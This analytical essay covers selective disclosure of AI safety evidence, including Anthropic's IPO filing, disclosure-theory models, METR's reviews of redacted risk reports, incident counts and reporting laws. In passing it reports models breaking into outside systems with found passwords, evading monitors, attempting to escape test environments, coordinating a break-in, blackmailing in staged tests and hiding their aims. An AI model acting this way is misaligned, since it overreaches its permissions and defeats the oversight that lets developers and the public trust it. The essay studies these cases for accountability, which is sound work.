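On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for the share sale it completed in November. US securities law makes a company liable to investors if its prospectus omits a risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that Anthropic had long been able to talk about danger as part of its brand, but now had to describe it to prospective investors or risk being sued.

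*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks.

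Anthropic gave investors warnings that few companies would volunteer in an advertisement, and some bear directly on what outsiders can know. The company said that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and have become better at hiding their aims. Its ability to measure whether they are behaving as intended may therefore decline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also reports a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

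Still, the legal duty to warn investors about risks has produced fewer revelations than the headlines suggest. The blackmail tests and the break-ins were already public. Lawyers also have a strong incentive to list every danger they can think of, because each extra warning helps protect the company from lawsuits. The list is 69,800 words long, which would take about five hours to read, and it doesn't show which dangers Anthropic's staff consider likely.

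Critics disagree about how candid Anthropic's S-1 filing was. Mills calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated misbehaving models as a routine problem, and played down the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Both can be right, because the filing's warnings were extreme for a prospectus but mild given that Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of disaster as high as 25 percent.

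In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic had to describe risks to shareholders and wrote little about risks to everyone else. The two overlap only when harm to the public would also cost Anthropic a lot of money. According to Mowshowitz, the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. A fault that did $10 million of damage to the public would cost less than 0.1% of that amount, so most investors could ignore it even if Anthropic had to pay for all of the damage.

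The duty to disclose is also weaker after the sale. A listed company has to file regular reports, but it generally doesn't have to announce every important fact as soon as it learns of it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue over silence alone under the main rule against securities fraud. They can sue if a company leaves out facts and the omission makes something it did say misleading. A lab that publishes a detailed safety report therefore gives shareholders more statements to challenge than one that publishes nothing. But courts have let investors sue companies that described a problem as only a possibility after it had already happened, which is a good reason to be specific about past incidents.

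Bad news can lower a company's share price even if no one sues. Anthropic has some protection from its shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will choose most of the board. The founders together control 50.1 percent of the ordinary vote, so outside investors can't vote them out for publishing an embarrassing test result.

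Shareholders can sell their shares, however, and that would hurt Anthropic. Its employees own stock, and by Mowshowitz's count it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so it may need to raise more money. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company has also told investors its views on safety could bring "political backlash". An executive who wants staff to speak less about danger can now cite that warning in the prospectus.

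By 5 December Anthropic's shares had traded for little more than two weeks, too short a time to see any change in what it publishes. Any change will be easier to see in whether it still reports faults too small to matter to investors, such as the false tip its model sent to the Philadelphia police, since it would probably have to disclose large incidents anyway.

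## How selective release biases the public evidence on AI risk

Selective release means choosing which results to publish based on what they show. It can make AI look safer or more dangerous than it is, even if every published result is true. The size of this bias depends on how often people publish each kind of result.

### What readers see of a hundred tests

Suppose labs run 100 internal tests and 40 give worrying results. If the labs publish 90 percent of the reassuring results and 30 percent of the worrying ones, readers see 54 reassuring results and 12 worrying ones, so only 18 percent of the published results are worrying. If the labs reverse those rates, perhaps because frightening results bring attention, readers see 18 reassuring results and 36 worrying ones. The worrying share rises to 67 percent, even though the models are equally dangerous in both cases.

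A reader who knew the release rates could correct for them. Dividing the 12 worrying results by 0.3 gives 40, and dividing the 54 reassuring ones by 0.9 gives 60. The reader needs only the ratio between the rates, three to one in the first case, to recover the true share. Every row of the table below starts from the same published record, in which 18 percent of test results are worrying.

| Chance that labs publish a reassuring result, compared with a worrying one | True share of worrying tests |
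|---|---|
| One third as high | 7 percent |
| Equal | 18 percent |
| Three times as high | 40 percent |
| Ten times as high | 69 percent |

Nobody outside the labs knows how many of the unpublished results are worrying. People inside may not know either, unless someone keeps a list of the results that nobody wrote up. Disclosing the total number of tests would help, even without details of the unpublished ones. For example, if the labs had run 100 tests and published 66, of which 12 were worrying, a reader could work out that between 12 and 46 of the 100 results were worrying, depending on the other 34.

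The figures in California's complaint against OpenAI allow a rough estimate of one such rate. If they are correct, OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control in testing, which is at most about a third and close to the invented 30 percent above. But the complaint is one side's account in a court case, and OpenAI may have found some of the other incidents only after it published its count. The complaint also doesn't include the number of reassuring results OpenAI withheld, so readers still can't calculate the ratio.

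### When silence gives a lab away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 why hiding bad news might not work. In an AI version of their argument, every lab has run the same safety test, and outsiders know this. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer models. A lab can publish its true score or stay silent, but it can't fake one. It wants outsiders to think its score is as high as possible.

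Suppose labs' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every lab stayed silent, outsiders would assume each one had the average score, 0.5, so any lab above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those labs had published, outsiders would know that the silent ones scored between 0 and 0.5 and would assume 0.25, so labs between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only a lab with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

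If labs behaved like this, selective release would hardly matter, but the argument assumes that publishing does a lab no harm. In 1983, Robert Verrecchia added a penalty for publishing. Suppose that publishing hurts a lab as much as losing 0.1 of its score would, because rivals learn from the details or lawyers quote them. A lab with score *t* then gets *t* − 0.1 by publishing. If every lab below *t* is silent, outsiders assume that a silent lab scored *t*/2. Publishing and staying silent are equally good for the lab when *t* is 0.2, so the least safe fifth of labs withhold their scores, even though the harm that deters them from publishing has nothing to do with safety.

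Ronald Dye's 1985 model drops a different assumption. Publishing is free in it, but outsiders can't tell whether a silent lab is hiding a bad result or never ran the test. Four assumptions are enough to work out which labs stay silent.

- Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and labs that have tested are no safer or more dangerous on average than labs that haven't.
- A share *p* of the labs has tested. Outsiders know *p*, but not which labs they are.
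- A lab that has tested can publish its true score or say nothing. A lab that hasn't tested can't prove it.
- Each lab wants the highest estimate it can get, and outsiders draw the correct conclusion from silence.

Labs that have tested will publish above some cutoff *t* and stay silent below it. The silent labs are then a mixture. Untested labs make up 1 − *p* of all labs and have an average score of 1/2. Labs that tested and scored below *t* make up *p* × *t* of all labs and average *t*/2. Outsiders give every silent lab the average of this mixture. A lab exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way, so its own score has to equal that average:

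*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution simplifies to

*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

If half the labs have tested, the cutoff is √0.5/(1 + √0.5), or about 0.41. If 90 percent have tested, it falls to √0.1/(1 + √0.1), or about 0.24. If all of them have tested, it falls to zero, as Grossman and Milgrom found.

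| Out of 100 labs | Half have tested | 90 percent have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Have not tested | 50 | 10 |
| Tested and stay silent | 21 | 22 |
| Publish | 29 | 68 |
| Average published score | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The true average is 0.5 in both columns. When more labs test, about the same number hide a result, but the hidden results are worse. The share of silent labs that are hiding something also rises, from less than a third when half the labs have tested to about two thirds when 90 percent have.

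Outsiders in Dye's model judge labs correctly on average because they lower their estimates for silent ones, though they can't tell whether a silent lab has no results or is withholding them. Volunteers did worse when Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had them play a disclosure game for money. Players who had to interpret silence were not suspicious enough, and players with bad news often withheld it. A journalist who averages only the published scores also fails to account for silence, and gets 0.71 or 0.62 instead of 0.5.

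A lab that has reported the same test for every previous model can't easily drop it, because readers will notice. Dye's model fits new dangers better, because labs design many of those tests in-house and outsiders won't notice the absence of a test they have never heard of. The direction of the bias also depends on what a lab wants people to believe. A lab that wants its model to seem highly capable at hacking will publish high hacking scores and withhold low ones, and the same equations then predict that the public will be too alarmed.

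### The late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

In March 2025, Google released a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model and announced that it beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published no model card. Readers knew to expect a test report and could see that it was missing. Google published a six-page card three weeks later, which one expert on AI governance called "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report came out in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

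At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google promised to report its models' abilities and risks publicly and to disclose whether outside bodies had tested them. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking that promise. They also objected that the company would not confirm whether Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part in the tests.

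Critics treated Google's silence as bad news, much as Grossman and Milgrom's theory predicts, but their criticism did not get the report published quickly. In the theory, sellers disclose because buyers pay less for a product they know nothing about. Google got bad press for the delay but probably lost few sales, because few people choose a chatbot by reading its model card.

Google's answer to the letter also suggests that companies sometimes withhold information that would help their reputation. The company told Nolan that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, which it had previously refused to confirm even though it made Google look better. Perhaps its staff were following a general habit of not discussing testers, or the institute preferred not to be named. Nothing suggests that the tests had gone badly. The harm was that people used the model for about three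 months before outsiders could read a full account of its risks, although the benchmark scores were available on the first day.

Meta's model card for Llama 4 that spring was about as short, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. That argument is partly reasonable, since a weaker model adds less danger, but OpenAI was deciding for itself which of its models counted as frontier.

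### How a field can lean without hiding anything

Readers could recover the truth in the earlier example because the missing results existed somewhere. They can't recover it that way under industrial selection, in which a company funds honest researchers whose methods favour its product, because no results are missing.

Holman and Bruner's main example in 2017 was a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so some researchers judged a drug by whether it suppressed the extra beats. Manufacturers supported this work, and doctors prescribed the drugs widely. Researchers in a large American trial later counted deaths instead. They found that 63 of 755 patients taking either of two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. The earlier researchers had measured the extra beats correctly,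 but suppressing them didn't keep patients alive.

Funding can quickly change the share of papers that report worrying results, even when researchers publish everything they find. In a hypothetical field, fifty researchers test models with a method that gives worrying results 20 percent of the time, and fifty use one that gives them 60 percent of the time. Each publishes one paper a year, so 40 percent of papers are worrying. A company then funds the first group, allowing each researcher in it to publish three papers a year, and the worrying share immediately falls to 30 percent. If the next generation of researchers chooses methods in proportion to the papers it reads, three quarters will use the funded method, and the share will fall to 24 percent. A generation later, it will be 21 percent.

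To detect this bias, readers would have to notice that the two methods disagree and ask which one better predicts what happens in use. A list of unpublished tests would not expose it. Industrial selection may also help explain why drug trials paid for by manufacturers favour the product more often than other trials do, even though they are no less careful.

AI labs can also make a test give results that suit them by training a model until it does well on that test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that outsiders struggle to tell whether labs' training has made models safer or only taught them to game the published benchmarks. A philanthropist who fears catastrophe can bias the evidence in the opposite direction by paying for methods that tend to find danger.

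### What companies publish about safety

Counts of published papers show which subjects get attention, but not why. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving the human feedback that labs use in training, and 19 were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Together these made up more than three fifths of the total. Nine papers tested models for dangerous abilities. One was about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise harmful in order to study them. None was about controlling a model that might be working against its developer, or specifically about the safety of many AI systems acting together.

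Commercial usefulness partly explains which safety research companies publish. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend customers. Interpretability has less obvious commercial value, but Delaney and colleagues note that it is relatively unproblematic to publish. Some work on resisting attacks is riskier to publish because it could show attackers how to get past a model's defences. A count of published papers therefore doesn't separate what companies study from what they are willing to release. Delaney and colleagues call the absence of unpublished work a potentially significant limitation.

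"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" considered what companies stood to gain from each subject in reputation, regulation and usefulness. It predicted little growth in three neglected areas: model organisms, groups of AI systems, and models that are safe by design. The prediction was too pessimistic about model organisms, on which Anthropic has since published prominent work. The gap on groups of AI systems looks more serious now, because hundreds of agents coordinated the break-in at Hugging Face two years after the period the paper covered. DeepMind had published research on how AI systems interact in general, but a reader who judged the danger by the number of safety papers from the leading labs would have thought it negligible.

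Strauss and colleagues (2025) found gaps of a different kind in 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published from January 2020 to March 2025. Besides the decline in company research on bias, they found too little work on medicine, finance, misinformation, addictive features, invented facts and copyright. Companies might avoid these subjects because a bad result could bring a lawsuit or a new regulation. But the gaps were not confined to companies. Universities could study these subjects too, though only the companies have records of how people use the products.

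In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Midjourney and xAI each scored 14 out of 100. A company may have competitive reasons to hide its training data and computing power, but it is less clear how a rival would benefit from an estimate of how many users the company's chatbot had misled about their health.

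Labs can also publish an accurate score that misleads because it is the best of many attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test several versions privately and make only the best one public. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

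When a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score, luck alone can inflate the result. Suppose that a company submits 27 equally good versions, and that chance moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will on average be about 20 points above that version's true level. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain from picking the best is real. Chatbot Arena's organisers disputed several figures in "The Leaderboard Illusion" and defended testing before release as useful to developers. Meta's Llama 4 had also ranked near the top with an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download later ranked far lower.

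Running many tests and reporting only one can distort safety results in either direction. A company could try 27 sets of questions and report only the one on which its model behaved best. A researcher who wants headlines could write 27 scenarios designed to elicit blackmail from a model and report only the one that produced it most often. Readers could account for this selection if the authors disclosed how many attempts they had made.

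### What METR saw that the public did not

The best way to measure the bias is to let someone read both the published and the withheld evidence. METR read both several times in 2026, mostly at Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August in a redacted version, voluntarily discloses a good deal of bad news about the company. One example is the headline of The Next Web's article *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists others, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also rated one risk higher than it thought its own arguments required, to allow for uncertainty. It had a copy of its Mythos 5 model search internal messages, documents and code for anything the draft had omitted,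 misrepresented or redacted too heavily. According to The Next Web, the model took 24 minutes and first stated that it had a conflict of interest.

Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's admissions of embarrassing results reassuring only if the company has not left out something worse. The same reasoning appears in Grossman's and Milgrom's models. Readers know the worst if a lab publishes everything down to its worst result, but if it publishes several embarrassing results and hides a far more serious one, its apparent candour misleads them more than publishing nothing would have.

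For METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models low as of July, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

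In this case, the withheld evidence was worse than the published evidence, but it did not change the main conclusion. The review was fairly light, since the reviewers read a single document and did not inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's check.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how agents get past a monitor could help someone do it again. But it could still have told readers that its monitoring was weaker than the rest of the report implied. METR later did so with Anthropic's permission, so the company evidently didn't consider that conclusion dangerous.

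A similar gap appeared in November over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a lab that uses its models to help build their successors may move too fast for anyone to check the new models. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

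The public sentence was true as a central estimate, but it left out how close the number was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. Neither detail would have helped rivals. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version had less reason to suspect this.

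METR also made its own estimate. Most of its team thought that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. As in Verrecchia's model, a real competitive cost justifies some silence and makes any other reason for it harder to notice.

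Withheld evidence has not always made so much difference. Early in 2026, METR studied the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it found no redacted information that mattered to its conclusions. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) checked the five redactions planned for the public version of an earlier Anthropic report against the full text, and judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was more critical, finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic agreed to changes.

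These reviews show that the gap between public and private evidence varies a lot by subject. We can't conclude from them that Anthropic became more secretive during the year, because they cover different subjects, and methods for speeding up research are more useful to a rival than most safety findings.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and ties too close for an auditor, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Such ties would normally make a reviewer too lenient, so they are a reason to be cautious about METR's agreement that the risk was low. They also make its criticism of the monitoring more believable, because friends of the company had little reason to invent it.

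### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September 2026 Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of model behavior that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had evaded restrictions or monitors, escaped from test environments, set up message boards and hijacked websites. Many cases were not yet public, and Mills's sources expected the total to grow. Labs had described only dozens of incidents to the public in any detail.

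The total may be less alarming than it sounds. It includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents were not known to have harmed anyone. Some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. In tests for its system card, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, but Anthropic had chosen tasks that the model could not solve without escaping. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Labs carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so the count can be large even when the rate is low.

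A low rate can still be too high if a single successful attempt could do serious damage. Outsiders lack a breakdown of the total into cases where someone had set a trap and cases where nobody had, along with the number of runs of each kind. Without it, readers can cite the same number as grounds for either alarm or reassurance.

Counts of public incidents are also a poor guide to whether models are becoming more dangerous. If 40 serious incidents happen each year and labs publish 30 percent of them, readers hear of 12. If a scandal then leads the labs to publish 60 percent, readers hear of 24 and may conclude that the danger has doubled. A similar change in reporting probably contributed to the wave of disclosures after the break-in at Hugging Face, when labs searched their old records and journalists started asking about incidents. The models had also become more capable, so part of the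 rise may reflect an increase in incidents.

Even after an incident becomes public, a lab can influence what people think it shows. Anthropic wrote to Congress that break-ins by its models were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test rather than a sign of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin raised the letter among other complaints, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have been handled better. The misconfiguration was real, but it explains only how the models got out, not why they attacked what they found. If researchers attribute such a case to a faulty test setup, they stop counting it as evidence on misalignment, even though the incident is public.

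### Where the record probably misleads

Selective release biases the evidence in different directions for different kinds of risk, mainly because some frightening results hurt the organization that produced them, while others make it look good.

| Kind of risk | Probable direction of the bias | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in products, including harm to children | Reassurance | The company is to blame for the fault and holds the records that would reveal it |
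| Job losses | Reassurance | Labs gain more from publishing gains in productivity |
| Weak control over models inside labs | Reassurance | The public sees few of the incidents and little of the monitoring |
| Hacking ability of a new model | Alarm | A strong result also advertises the model |
| Blackmail and similar behaviour in staged tests | Alarm | Readers mistake the rate in a staged test for the rate in ordinary use |
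| Help with biological weapons | Unknown | Funders and safety reviewers push in opposite directions |
| Speed of automated AI research | Unknown | Labs play it down in one setting and boast about it in another |

The evidence of withholding is strongest for product faults, because courts and leaks have exposed what Meta's researchers found and what its lawyers wanted to keep out of writing. AI labs have similar reasons to keep quiet, though they may behave better than Meta. For job losses, the evidence consists mostly of a few people's accounts of OpenAI, so the direction of the bias is plausible but far less certain. Outside economists can also study employment without a lab's permission, which limits how much a company can hide.

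Public evidence on loss of control overstates some risks and understates others. A newspaper reader who remembers the blackmail headlines probably overestimates both how often Claude would resort to blackmail in ordinary use and how well labs watch the agents they run themselves. Publishing more staged tests would not correct the second error. So far, only one external review has compared the public and private evidence on Anthropic's monitoring closely enough to find a gap between them, and other labs may be better or worse.

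The bias towards alarm about hacking is probably temporary, because labs make their strongest claims when they announce a model, and outside testers then confirm some and cast doubt on others, as happened with Mythos Preview. Labs also withhold the most dangerous methods, so the public may hear too much about how impressive a model is and too little about the specific security flaws it has found.

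Evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. Philanthropists worried about catastrophe paid for much of the early research, which may have made the results more alarming. On the other hand, a responsible lab would not publish an experiment that showed exactly how a model had helped someone make a virus, but it could safely publish one in which the model was useless. Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and had blocked possible attempts at misuse. Both statements support the company's strict filters, but outsiders can't check them against the details, which Anthropic has good reason to keep secret. Reports of blocked attempts also leave out any attempts the filters missed.

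Anthropic's risk report used calmer wording about automated research than its staff polls would have suggested. In informal votes that Brinsa describes, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast. A lab could honestly publish the 12 to impress investors, or "not yet by a factor of 2" to avoid regulation.

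Outsiders can't even guess the direction of the bias when a company publishes almost nothing. Such a company may be hiding terrible results, or it may never have looked for any. An outsider in Dye's model would give both kinds of company the same middling score, but a company that has never tested its AI model can't fix faults it doesn't know about.

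## Rules and outside checks that change the incentive to disclose

A company that hides a bad result usually expects publishing it to hurt the company more than staying silent. Lawmakers can change that by punishing concealment, and outside testers can by finding the result themselves. The field's first efforts did neither, because their organizers worried mainly about researchers publishing too much.

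### Publication norms and ethics boards

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, has done some of the most detailed work on how to publish AI research responsibly. Its advice covers limiting release to prevent harm. It recommends that researchers whose work could be misused first assess the risk, ideally with colleagues or an internal panel, and then choose how to release the work. They can release it in stages, wait until a safeguard is ready, announce a release date so that others can prepare, or hold the work until another group is about to publish something similar. The Partnership thinks the responsible choice in most cases is to publish as openly as possible.

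In 2020 NeurIPS, a large AI conference, began requiring authors to discuss the social impact of their work, and a year later it replaced the required statement with a checklist. Little is known about the effect of such rules, and nobody seems to have measured whether these ones reduced misuse.

Norms of this kind do little about harmful silence, because they apply only when somebody wants to publish. They don't apply when a manager stops a study of how a chatbot affects children. Scientists who would criticise a paper for revealing too much can't criticise one they have never heard of. The norms also give companies a respectable way to describe secrecy. The Partnership on AI's list of things that could go wrong includes a company that protects its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

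Some of the Partnership's ideas could be used to discourage labs from withholding results. Before running a safety test, a lab could announce when it will publish the results, or it could promise to reconsider each withheld result every six months. Readers would then notice if the lab didn't follow through.

Ethics boards have a similar weakness. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes a board that would review models and papers before release, commission outside checks and report to the company's directors. With enough power, it could veto or delay a release, but a veto can't force a company to publish anything. The board would help more if it received a list of every paper the company had refused to release and could publish how many there were.

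The record of real boards is mixed. DeepMind's internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google closed an outside advisory council one week after announcing it, because of protests over some of its members. Advisers can embarrass a company by resigning, though only once. At Axon, which makes Taser weapons, nine of eleven board members resigned in 2022 when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

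### What California, New York and the European Union require

Reporting laws mainly affect the reputational reasons for withholding. When only one lab reports its faults, it looks worse than the others, so requiring every large lab to report should reduce the harm to a lab's reputation from disclosure. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how uneven voluntary reporting was in the spring of 2026. METR found 24 incidents described in enough detail in public documents, 21 in Anthropic's system cards and three in an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more with METR anonymously. Ranking labs by the public count would make Anthropic look the most dangerous, but it may just have documented more of its incidents.

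California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, both cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, compares the two.

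The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The table combines the Act with the code.

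| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Almost the same | A summary of the training data, and summaries of the safety framework and model report where these help others to assess or reduce risk |
| What only officials get | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from internal use | The same | Full safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
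| What a lab may redact | Trade secrets, and details that threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same emergencies | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
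| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

None of the three lets a lab redact a passage because it is embarrassing. In both states the lab must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. But neither state's law provides for routine checks of these justifications.

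### What the reporting duties miss

SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", and the definition is narrow. It covers these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
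- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It could count only as deception, and lawyers could dispute whether agents that used an improvised message board were deceiving OpenAI. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not count. The theft of a model's weights would not count either if the thieves used them only to steal money, unless the losses were enormous. Oddly, the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers uses a wider definition, which includes damage to property after a theft of weights.

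A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to outsiders, so models kept inside a lab are mostly exempt. A research model that OpenAI used in-house carried out most of the break-in. Under SB 53, the lab must send the state a confidential summary of such a model's risks every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the lab chooses. New York's law allows only the three-month schedule.

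New York's deadline is also harder to avoid. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident, while New York's 72 hours can also begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. When an alarm went off at OpenAI on 27 June, staff decided to let the test continue. If that incident had met the legal definition, OpenAI could have told California officials that it discovered nothing until Hugging Face called in July. New York officials could still have asked whether the alarm gave staff reason to believe that an incident had happened.

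The state penalties are too small to change a large lab's calculations. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. By the earlier formula, a company that cares only about its own losses reports a fault when the chance of exposure is above P/(P + C). Suppose the loss from the bad news (P) and the extra loss for hiding it (C) are each $100 million. A $1 million fine raises C to $101 million and lowers the threshold from 50 percent to 49.8 percent. The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover up to $1.5 billion, which would lower the threshold to about 6 percent. But that assumes the maximum fine, and as of early December the Commission had not yet opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic.

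Regulators may not receive everything they ask for. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". The state's suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance under laws much older than SB 53. It may rely on those laws partly because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly.

It is too early to know whether these duties have made labs more open. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must give the legislature its first anonymised summary from January 2027, and New York's equivalent is due a year later. A federal law could override the state laws before then. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that US senators were negotiating a bill that would do so, while giving AI companies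 a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models. How much outsiders would learn under such a law depends on what it would require labs to publish.

### Reviewers who can read the redactions

A lab that says it withholds details to protect the public can let an outside reviewer check that claim. The reviewer compares the full report with the public version, judges whether seeing each missing passage would change a reader's conclusion, and publishes those judgments without the missing text. Dangerous or commercially valuable details can stay secret while the conclusion, which usually can't hurt anyone, is disclosed. This makes the review the most direct check on a lab that cites harm or competition to hide that it is protecting its reputation.

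METR has reviewed Anthropic's redactions, judging one set fair and finding that another had made the company's monitoring look stronger than it was. Anthropic has also changed a report after METR criticised it. But each review depended on the company's consent. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), any of the four participating companies could have withdrawn at any point without METR telling the public. All four stayed, but if one had left after seeing a bad draft, readers would not have known the draft existed. METR could let the public see such withdrawals by naming the participants before the work starts.

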